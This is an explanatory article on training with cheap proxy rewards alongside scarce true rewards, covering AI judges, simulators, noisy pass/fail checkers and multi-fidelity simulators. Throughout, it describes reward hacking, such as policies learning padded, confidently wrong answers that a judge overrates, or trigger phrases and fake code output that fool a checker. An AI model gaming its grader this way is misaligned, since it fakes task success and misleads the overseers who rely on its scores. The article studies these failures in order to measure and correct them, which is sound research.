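# Combining cheap proxy rewards with sparse true rewards in reinforcement learning

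## Proxy rewards, true rewards and the reason to train on both

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt and receives a grade, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour with good grades becomes more common. In many problems, the grade that people want, called the true reward, is too hard to collect for every attempt. It may be a robot's success in the physical world, a specialist's verdict on a medical answer, or a formal proof. An easier grade to collect, called a proxy reward, is usually available from a simulator, a hand-written score or another AI model acting as a judge. It covers every attempt but is sometimes wrong.

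Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed the problem in a 2016 post on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a setting in which the system receives a hard-to-measure true reward on only a few episodes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which drew heavily on that post, gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The true reward is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to repeat for every training run, so the robot learns from a proxy, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can pass that test by hiding the mess under the rug. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, December 2016) formalized the setting, with some environments that return a reward and others that do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues,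 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

### Policy, reward and preference

A policy is the system under training, seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers inside the system. For a language model, $s$ can be the question and $a$ the whole answer. A reward $r(s,a,s')$ is a number for one step, in which action $a$ turned situation $s$ into $s'$. The return adds up the rewards of a whole attempt, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

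$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

If a model writes one answer and gets one grade, the return is simply that grade. Training tries to raise the average return $J(\theta)$, and the policy gradient is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the average rises fastest. For a one-step attempt it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

In practice the algorithm samples some attempts, computes the change to $\theta$ that would make each one more likely, multiplies each change by that attempt's grade, and averages the results. This average is only an estimate of the true direction, and a poor one when the sample is small.

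Experts often compare two answers instead of scoring one. The record of such a comparison is a preference label: a question $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, links these labels to rewards by assuming that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

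A reward gap of 0.6 gives the better answer a 65% chance of winning a comparison. A gap of 0.1 gives it a 52.5% chance, which is hard to distinguish from 50% without well over a thousand comparisons. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level.

A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that predicts rewards. Its usual training, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets it out, makes the observed winners as probable as possible over $N$ labels by minimising

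$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x^{(i)}, y_w^{(i)}) - r_\phi(x^{(i)}, y_l^{(i)})\big)$$

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe for chat models, which is to teach a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. Lambert calls the reward model's signal "at best a proxy objective". The experts' labels are observations of the true reward, but a network fitted to those labels is another proxy with its own errors.

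Whatever the proxy is, one can always write

$$r_{\text{true}} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

where $g$ is an unknown correction. This is true by definition, since $g$ is just the difference. It becomes useful when $g$ is simpler than the true reward itself, for instance because the proxy is right nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, build a training method on that possibility. One of their examples is a traffic controller whose proxy is the average speed of the cars. The policy can raise the average by having vehicles block the on-ramps to the highway.

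### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a language model answers technical questions. Expert grades are expensive, while an AI judge's scores are nearly free. The model produces three kinds of answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | True reward (expert) | Judge score | Correction $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 60% | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Detailed | 38% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
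| Padded, with confident errors | 2% | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |

The starting policy has a mean true reward of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.728. Its mean judge score, calculated the same way, is 0.682.

A policy trained on the judge alone for long enough ends up writing only padded answers. The judge score climbs to 0.9 and the true reward drops to 0.2. The true reward rises at first, because early updates mostly move probability from concise answers to detailed ones, which the expert also prefers. The later fall is called overoptimization. An audit of the starting policy would not have raised much alarm. The judge's average absolute error on that policy's answers is only 0.074, since the ones it gets badly wrong are so rare.

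Collecting more judge scores does not average out a judge's preference for padding, because the judge makes the same mistake on every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the policy updates that different reward sources give on identical samples of mathematical answers. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction of the expected update, because the errors pulled in unrelated directions and cancelled across the batch. The expected update did lose its direction when the same share was flipped by one rule for all questions (the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones).

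Without the judge, the policy trains on expert grades alone. Suppose it has one adjustable number per kind of answer, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The exact policy gradient for each kind is then its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. For detailed answers, this is 0.38 × (0.8 − 0.728), or about 0.027. An estimate from a single graded answer has a standard deviation of about 0.37. Averaging over ten grades reduces the standard deviation to 0.12, which is still more than four times the gradient. It takes around 180 grades for a single update to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the gradient.

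Subtracting the mean grade from every grade is a standard technique, and in this simple example it removes most of the noise for detailed answers. Real grades are noisier because they vary within each kind of answer and experts disagree. Subtracting the mean also does not make rare answers more common. About 82% of batches of ten contain no padded answer, and updates from those batches can barely push padded answers down.

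### Three real pairs of signals

**Simulator and robot.** Trials on a working robot are slow and can be unsafe, while a coarse simulator takes little time or compute to run. The same action can move the simulated robot differently from the real one, so their returns can differ even when both use the same reward formula. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) studies this setup on robotics benchmarks, using a small amount of data from the target environment and a large amount from a coarse simulator. The target environments were also simulated, so the results are only indirect evidence about real robots.

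**AI judge and expert.** Evidence on how well AI judges agree with human experts is mixed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a result of over 80% agreement between strong judges and human preferences on general chat, and adds that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. Agreement looks worse in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems, then gave the same comparisons to three AI judges. The judges generally picked the same best system as the physicians, but agreed less on the order of all four. The rank correlation, averaged over the five qualities rated (including accuracy and completeness), was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.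 Pooling the judges gave −0.07. These numbers are rough because each ranking covers only four systems, and OpenEvidence, whose own tool ranked first, sent out the surveys. The physicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since two physicians rating the same pair of answers agreed about three times in four.

Other comparisons found much closer agreement between AI judges and experts. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, reports a correlation of 0.96 between AI judges and a security expert who used the same rubric. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, two of the three judges matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60 against 0.59). Both benchmarks break the grading into specific criteria, but this doesn't guarantee accurate grades. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge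 is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had the evaluation criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it scored AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam above the examiners' marks every time and missed most of the legal weaknesses they found. None of these studies trained a policy against the judge, so even the good figures describe only answers that had not been optimised for the judge's score.

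**Answer voting and formal proof.** A language model can attempt the same mathematical problem several times and treat its most common final answer as correct. This requires nothing beyond the attempts, but it rewards a mistake when the mistake is the most common answer. A more demanding check is a proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes a vote among eight attempts and sends only the winning answer to Lean. The answer earns a positive reward for being correct only if Lean confirms it. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, scored 59.6% on 500 competition problems after training on votes alone, 66.4% after training on the combination, and 68.4% after training on the known answers.

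By contrast, the voting errors that Wilson and colleagues measured were as scattered as those of a random reward, and on five models the expected update from voting had the same direction as the update from known answers. The two findings are compatible because Wilson and colleagues claim this match only for single updates, not whole runs. In their own experiments, training on known answers still gave better final results. They expect voting to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, or where training returns to the same problems until the errors accumulate.

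Even a proof checked in Lean can give the wrong grade, though people treat it as correct, because software must first translate the problem into formal language and sometimes does so badly. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, 84.5% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 75.9% for an AI judge.

### What one can do with the proxy

One option is to correct the proxy and then optimise it. The learner estimates $g$ from the scarce true labels, adds it to the proxy, and trains on the sum as if it were the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this in rounds. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its attempts and those of a trusted reference policy, and refit $g$. On benchmarks designed to make policies exploit a bad reward, this method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, though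 the preferences were simulated with the Bradley–Terry formula rather than collected from people. With this approach, every attempt gets a corrected grade, but $g$ has to be right for whatever attempts the policy learns to make. That is difficult in the running example, where someone must grade about fifty of the starting policy's answers, on average, to find one padded answer.

Another option is to add the unmodified proxy, with some weight $w$, to the true reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds credit for individual proof steps to the pass or fail of the whole proof, and this beat pass-or-fail training in most settings. This is an easy case because Lean also checks the steps, so the added signal is exact. A biased proxy makes the sum biased too. If the expert grades every answer in the running example, padded answers score higher than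 detailed ones only when $w$ exceeds 6. If the expert grades one answer in a hundred and ungraded answers count as zero, that threshold falls to 0.06.

The most cautious approach keeps the true reward as the only target and uses the proxy only as a control variate, to reduce noise. Liu and colleagues estimate the policy gradient from a few attempts in the target environment and use the simulator to cancel some of the noise in a way that does not bias the estimate on average. A bad simulator can therefore waste effort, but it does not change what the policy is learning to do. The method needs new true labels at every update, and its benefit depends on how strongly the two rewards are correlated. The correlation can be negative. In one test, Liu and colleagues set the simulator's reward to the exact negative of the true reward, and the method could still make use of it.

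## Measuring the proxy's error before training

All of these approaches work better if one knows how the proxy errs on the current policy's answers. Measuring those errors requires paired labels, which are answers with both a proxy score and a true grade. One can collect them by having the current policy answer questions from the training set, using the same sampling settings as in training, then scoring each answer with the proxy and having an expert grade it without seeing that score. Answers from an older model or a public benchmark are a poor substitute because their mix of outputs may differ from the current policy's.

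Each pair gives one observation of the correction, $g_i = t_i - p_i$, where $t_i$ is the true grade and $p_i$ the proxy score. Three summaries are worth computing: the mean of $g$, the mean of $g$ within each type of output, and the correlation between the two grades,

$$\text{corr} = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Outputs can be sorted into types by obvious features such as length, topic and format. If a type is defined only after looking at the worst errors, a fresh sample is needed to measure how common it is and how bad its errors are. Disagreement between experts also lowers the correlation, even for a perfect proxy, so it helps to have two experts grade some of the same answers.

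In the running example, the mean of $g$ is 0.728 − 0.682 = +0.046, so the judge is slightly harsh on average. That number is almost useless for predicting what training will do. If the judge scored every answer exactly 0.046 too low, the ranking of answers would be correct and so would the expected update. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1:

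$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

An error that is the same for every answer to a question is just as harmless if the algorithm compares only answers to the same question. But for robots and other agents whose attempts vary in length, a constant added at every step gives longer attempts more total reward, so the agent can learn to take longer than necessary.

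The judge's error varies with the type of answer, and this does change the update. With one adjustable number per type, as before, the exact gradients are:

| Kind of answer | Gradient from the expert | Gradient from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | −0.017 | −0.049 |
| Detailed | +0.027 | +0.045 |
| Padded, with confident errors | −0.011 | +0.004 |

The judge pushes concise and detailed answers in the right direction but padded answers in the wrong one, though at first this error is so small that few people would notice it.

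### What the correlation can miss

Under the starting policy, the judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.25 with the expert's, but the judge gives its highest scores to padded answers, which are the worst kind. Picking the answer with the highest judge score from 50 samples yields a padded answer about 64% of the time and an average true reward of about 0.42, compared with 0.73 for picking at random.

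A small audit may miss the problem. The chance that 50 random paired labels include no padded answer is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Such a sample contains only concise and detailed answers, which the judge and the expert rank the same way, so the measured correlation is 1. With one padded answer in the 50 and the rest in their usual proportions, the correlation is 0.25, and with two it is roughly zero. The audit's result therefore depends mostly on how many padded answers are in the sample.

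With 150 labels, the chance of missing the padded type falls to about 5%. In general, it takes about $3/p$ random labels to have a 95% chance of seeing a type at least once if it makes up a share $p$ of the outputs. A type that appears once in a thousand answers therefore takes about 3,000 labels to find with that probability. If 50 random labels reveal no serious errors, there could still be serious errors in nearly 6% of the policy's outputs. One example is enough to show that a type exists, but measuring its average error takes several.

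The correlation also depends on the policy used to measure it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that a chosen base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. In the paper's traffic simulator, the proxy, average speed, is correlated with shorter total commute times under a standard model of human driving. Training on average speed destroyed the correlation and produced a policy that earned less true reward than the base policy. The same happened in tests on pandemic control, blood glucose control and language-model training. The paper derives a guarantee from the correlation, but it requires a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

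In the running example, the correlation reaches zero when padded answers rise from 2% to 4% of the output, if the other two types keep their relative shares. With 30% concise, 60% detailed and 10% padded answers, the correlation is −0.25 and the mean true reward is 0.71, only slightly below its starting value.

### Correcting a pass/fail proxy

Many proxies return only pass or fail, for example unit tests, answer checkers and judges that answer yes or no. If the true reward $r^*$ is also 0 or 1, two numbers summarise the errors of the observed reward $\tilde r$. The false-positive rate $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-negative rate $\rho_1$ is the share of correct answers that fail:

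$$\rho_0 = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho_1 = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The denominator of $\rho_0$ is the number of wrong answers, which is easy to confuse with the total number of answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found that a language-model checker wrongly accepted 168 of 500 mathematical answers, or 33.6%. If half of the 500 were wrong, $\rho_0$ would be 67%. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 150 paired labels, half of them for wrong answers, the estimate of a true $\rho_0$ of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.035.

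Given the two rates, one can undo the errors on average. A correct answer passes with probability $1-\rho_1$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho_0$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\, r^*$$

Subtracting $\rho_0$ and dividing by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ gives a corrected reward whose average is $r^*$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

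With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the denominator is 0.7. A pass is then worth 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail is worth −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so they average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time and average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. (Both sums are exact before rounding.)

Dividing by 0.7 makes the reward noisier, multiplying its standard deviation by 1.43, and dividing by 0.3 would multiply it by 3.3. If the false positive and false negative rates add up to 1, correct and wrong answers pass equally often, so the true reward can't be recovered from the proxy.

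Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. Their other method, the forward correction, needs only $\rho_1$. It multiplies the gradient term of each passing answer by $\rho_1$ and that of each failing answer by $\rho_1 - 1$, which are +0.2 and −0.8 at the rates above. Correct answers then get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while wrong answers get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Lowering the probability of wrong answers is enough, because the probability they lose has to go to the correct ones. The forward correction involves no division, so it does not greatly amplify the noise.

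### What the correction adds

If the two rates really are constant, the uncorrected reward already gives an expected update in the right direction. The constant $\rho_0$ drops out, as any constant does, and what remains is the true gradient multiplied by $J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. This fits the finding by Wilson and colleagues that random flips leave the direction of the expected update alone. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequence for GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is an algorithm that samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In their model, the share $p$ of wrong answers changes as

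$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A positive $J$ makes wrong answers die out, only more slowly than with a perfect checker. At $J=0$ nothing is learned on average, and a negative $J$ makes wrong answers take over. Experiments on Python tasks reproduced the change of direction at zero.

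Real training runs are finite, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the scores from those Python experiments at $J = 0.3$. Training reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

The backward correction can also cancel out completely in GRPO. Suppose four of eight answers pass. Passes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and GRPO gives passes a weight of +1 and failures −1. The corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 have a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the weights are again +1 and −1. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they also stop subtracting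 the group's mean.

They tested both corrections on mathematics problems, deliberately adding errors to the reward. In the harder test, a wrong answer passed 20% of the time, and a correct answer failed 5% or 45% of the time depending on its format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected reward. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Uncorrected errors also lowered accuracy outside mathematics. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% without correction but stayed at about 74% with either correction.

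The other experiments used the natural errors of a rule-based answer checker. Such checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format, so the main unknown is $\rho_1$. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training with appeals, in which a random 10% of the rejected answers go to TinyV, a small language model that checks answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers pass. About 60 of the 600 rejected answers go to TinyV. If it overturns 15 of those rejections, the estimated number of false negatives is 15/0.1 = 150, and $\rho_1$ is about 150/(400 + 150), or 27%. A running average smooths the estimate across updates. The appeals take little compute (8,255 calls to TinyV in one run), and answers whose rejections are overturned also get their reward back.

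The table gives the average percentage correct on the six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | Language-model judge | Rule checker + appeals | Appeals + forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

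The full method beat the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models. Appeals alone did worse than the rule checker on three of them.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rate, because the corrected runs also normalise rewards differently from ordinary GRPO, which could help by itself. The forward weights are the observed reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient before clipping and other practical adjustments. That would explain why the forward method's scores hardly changed when Cai and colleagues deliberately gave it a wrong $\rho_1$. The backward method, which divides by its estimate, got worse when they set the rates too high. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

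### When the error rates change

The derivation requires every wrong answer to have the same chance of passing. In practice, $\rho_0$ is an average over the wrong answers that the current policy writes. Suppose 95% of wrong answers are ordinary mistakes that pass 5% of the time, and the other 5% open with a phrase that makes them pass 95% of the time. In this invented example, $\rho_0$ is an unremarkable 0.095. If the correction uses $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, a wrong answer with the phrase receives an average reward of 1.21, while a correct answer receives 1. Training on the corrected reward therefore encourages the phrase, and once half of the wrong answers use it, $\rho_0$ is 0.5.

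Egashira and colleagues trained two models on decimal arithmetic, where exact checking is easy, and planted specific errors in the checker. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every answer passed. When they halved the accepted range by keeping only one side of the right answer, the initial false-positive rate was lower but the final results were worse, apparently because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

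Other versions accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to get "python" into its answers, it learned to write code-like text with a made-up output. Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether answers that show it are better or worse than average. Harmful patterns led to collapse when they were common, but mostly faded away when they were rare. The fading may not carry over to the padded answers in the running example, because the judge there scores padding above everything else. In these experiments, a correct answer with no trigger still passed, so an answer that used the trick could at best tie with it.

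Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, make a related distinction between wrong answer keys. If the policy never produces the wrong answer in the key, all its attempts fail equally and it learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the wrong answer. An error rate over answer keys alone treats both cases the same, which is another reason to audit the policy's own outputs.

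*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally incomplete tests for code and found that the share of false positives did not grow during training. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an audit could identify before training. Gupta and Joshi report that this audit used 16 samples per task, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

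It therefore makes sense to measure $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ separately for each type of output, and to measure them again during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial features predict the checker's decisions, because their correction leaves a bias when those features also affect what the policy writes. Knowing the exact average rates does not remove this bias. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true rates.

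Appeals track $\rho_1$ as the policy changes, but not $\rho_0$. They send only rejected answers to the second checker, so if the policy learns to produce wrong answers that pass, appeals miss them. Measuring $\rho_0$ requires true grades for a random sample of the answers that passed.

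## Choosing which simulator to train in

A simulator's reward formula can be wrong, and so can its dynamics, the rules for how an action changes the situation. Errors in the dynamics are harder to handle because they accumulate. For example, a simulated car that grips slightly too well in one bend enters the next bend faster than the real car could. Engineers often have several simulators, ranging from fast and crude to slow and accurate, and must decide how long to train in each before running trials on the real machine.

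*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) lets the learning algorithm choose which simulator to train in. The same researchers also describe the framework in a journal article, *Real-World Reinforcement Learning via Multifidelity Simulators* (2015). The simulators form a chain $\Sigma_1, \dots, \Sigma_D$, with the cheapest first and the real system last. The algorithm tries to learn as much as it can at the cheap levels, which is safe only if their errors are in a particular direction.

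### Why the cheap simulator should be optimistic

Let $Q^*_i(s,a)$ be the return at level $i$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Cutler and colleagues require, for every situation and action,

$$Q^*_{i+1}(s,a) \le Q^*_i(s,a) + \beta_i$$

where $\beta_i$ is a tolerance that the user supplies. A cheap level may overrate an action by any amount, but it may not underrate one by more than $\beta_i$. Cutler and colleagues argue that real simulators often meet this condition, because crude ones tend to assume that every manoeuvre comes off perfectly.

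Suppose a model car can corner at one of three speeds, and earns a reward of 1 if it beats a target lap time and 0 otherwise. The table gives invented success rates on the real car and in two possible simulators.

| Cornering speed | Real car | Optimistic simulator | Pessimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With the optimistic simulator and $\beta = 0$, the learner tests all three speeds in simulation and then treats the simulated rates as upper limits for the real car. Fast has the highest limit, so the learner tries it first and measures about 0.2. Medium has the next-highest limit, 0.8, so the learner tries it next and measures 0.7. Slow cannot be worth more than 0.5, so the learner doesn't need to test it. At 20 laps per speed, this takes 40 real laps instead of 60. The learner used 20 of those laps unnecessarily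 because the simulator greatly overestimated the fast speed, but this error did not change the final choice.

Overrating actions does less harm here than it did with the AI judge, because the overrated actions get a real test first.

With the pessimistic simulator and $\beta = 0$, the learner tries slow on the real car, measures 0.5 and stops, because neither of the other speeds has a limit above 0.5. It never tries medium, and no number of extra laps at the slow speed would reveal the mistake.

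A larger tolerance fixes this but can require more real tests. The simulator underrates medium by 0.3, so the condition holds with $\beta = 0.3$, which raises the limits to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The learner then tests slow and medium, picks medium, and rules out fast without a real test. If the user cautiously sets $\beta$ above 0.4, the limit for fast exceeds 0.7, so all three speeds need real tests and the simulator doesn't reduce their number.

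Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), in *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, object that the user has to know $\beta$ in advance, which is generally impossible. Random paired trials can't establish $\beta$ either, because the condition covers every situation and action. Ordinary training is especially unlikely to expose a violation, because the learner avoids actions that score too low in the simulator. It therefore seems worth using a few real trials to test actions that score poorly in the simulator.

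### Moving up and down the chain

The algorithm learns a model of the rewards and dynamics at each level. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has enough observations to predict the result accurately. It gives unknown pairs an optimistic value, so trying them either earns a high return or shows that they are worse than expected.

1. Start in the cheapest simulator, with every value at the highest return possible, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
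2. Take the action with the highest estimated value and observe the reward and the next situation. Recalculate all values whenever a pair becomes known.
3. Move up a level after $m_{\text{known}}$ known pairs in a row. The values from the level below, plus $\beta$, become the starting values for unknown pairs at the new level.
4. Copy each newly learned reward and transition down to all the cheaper levels, where it overrides what the learner had learned there.
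5. Before each action above the cheapest level, check whether the level below already knows the chosen pair. If it doesn't, and the current level has taught the learner something new since it arrived, move down and plan again there.

In their experiments, Cutler and colleagues waited for several unknown pairs before moving down, to limit sampling in the cheap simulators.

The method of Cutler and colleagues is unusual because it lets the learner return to a lower-fidelity simulator. Earlier transfer methods carried values up once and then left the learner to finish on the real system. If the best policy in simulation takes tight turns that make the real car spin out, a one-way method has to use real laps to look for an alternative. Cutler and colleagues instead add the spin to the simulator's model, and the learner goes back there to find the best policy that avoids it.

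The theory sets the number of known pairs needed before moving up at

$$m_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4R_{\max}}{\bar\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the accuracy required of the learned models. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\bar\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 134 steps. The learner changes level at most $D + 2D|\Sigma|$ times, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of quantities to learn in a simulator, and the total number of samples is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. For the simplest case, a single choice among $A$ actions, each visit to a level takes on the order of

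$$\frac{A D^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{A^2 D}{\delta}$$

samples, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in reward and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. In that case, Cutler and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, any action the learner tries on the real system is either nearly optimal or one that only a real test could rule out. For tasks with many steps they can only show that the worst case is no worse than with one-way transfer.

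They illustrate the single-choice case with five actions and three levels, and treat an action as known after testing it 20 times. The expected rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 at the bottom level; 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 at the middle level; and 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 at the top level.

| Levels available | Cheapest | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 samples | 80 | 40 |
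| Middle and top | – | 100 | 40 |
| Top only | – | – | 100 |

If a sample required 1, 10 and 100 units of resources at the three levels, the totals would be 4,900, 5,000 and 10,000. Nearly all of the saving comes from the middle simulator. The first simulator rules out only one bad action, which the middle one would also have ruled out.

Cutler and colleagues then changed the top level so that the two actions that looked best in the middle simulator were no longer the best. Their method used 60 samples at the top level, compared with 80 for one-way transfer and 100 without simulators.

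### The remote-control car

The main experiments used a 1/16-scale rally car on an indoor track. The simplest simulator assumed the car followed the requested path exactly. A better one modelled wheel slip but became noticeably inaccurate above about 2 metres per second. The real car was the top level.

In one experiment, the learner chose a turning radius, a speed for the bends and a speed for the straights at the start of a three-lap run. With five options for each, there were 125 combinations. Each combination needed two trials on the real car, so learning without simulators would have taken at least 250 trials. One-way transfer and the method with backtracking both found the best setting within 60 real trials, but the method with backtracking needed fewer than half as many as one-way transfer. Both reached lap times of about 3.7 seconds.

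In a harder version, the car chose one of three radii and one of three speeds before every segment of the track. Averaged over only three runs, backtracking used 35% fewer real samples than one-way transfer, and both reached laps of just under 3.7 seconds. Training in the less accurate simulator had ruled out policies that were too slow, and training in the more accurate one had ruled out policies that took the bends too fast. Cutler and colleagues also ran a simulated navigation task 1,000 times, and backtracking needed less than half as many top-level samples as one-way transfer.

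### Choosing the level by uncertainty or by information per unit cost

The original algorithm learns about each pair of situation and action separately, which is inefficient for a robot because an action usually has similar effects at neighbouring positions. *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar, 2017) replaces the separate counts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that shares information between similar inputs and gives a variance for each prediction. The robot switches to the simulator one level below if the variance for its next action at that level is above a threshold. It switches to the level above once the variances of its last few actions add up to less than a second threshold.

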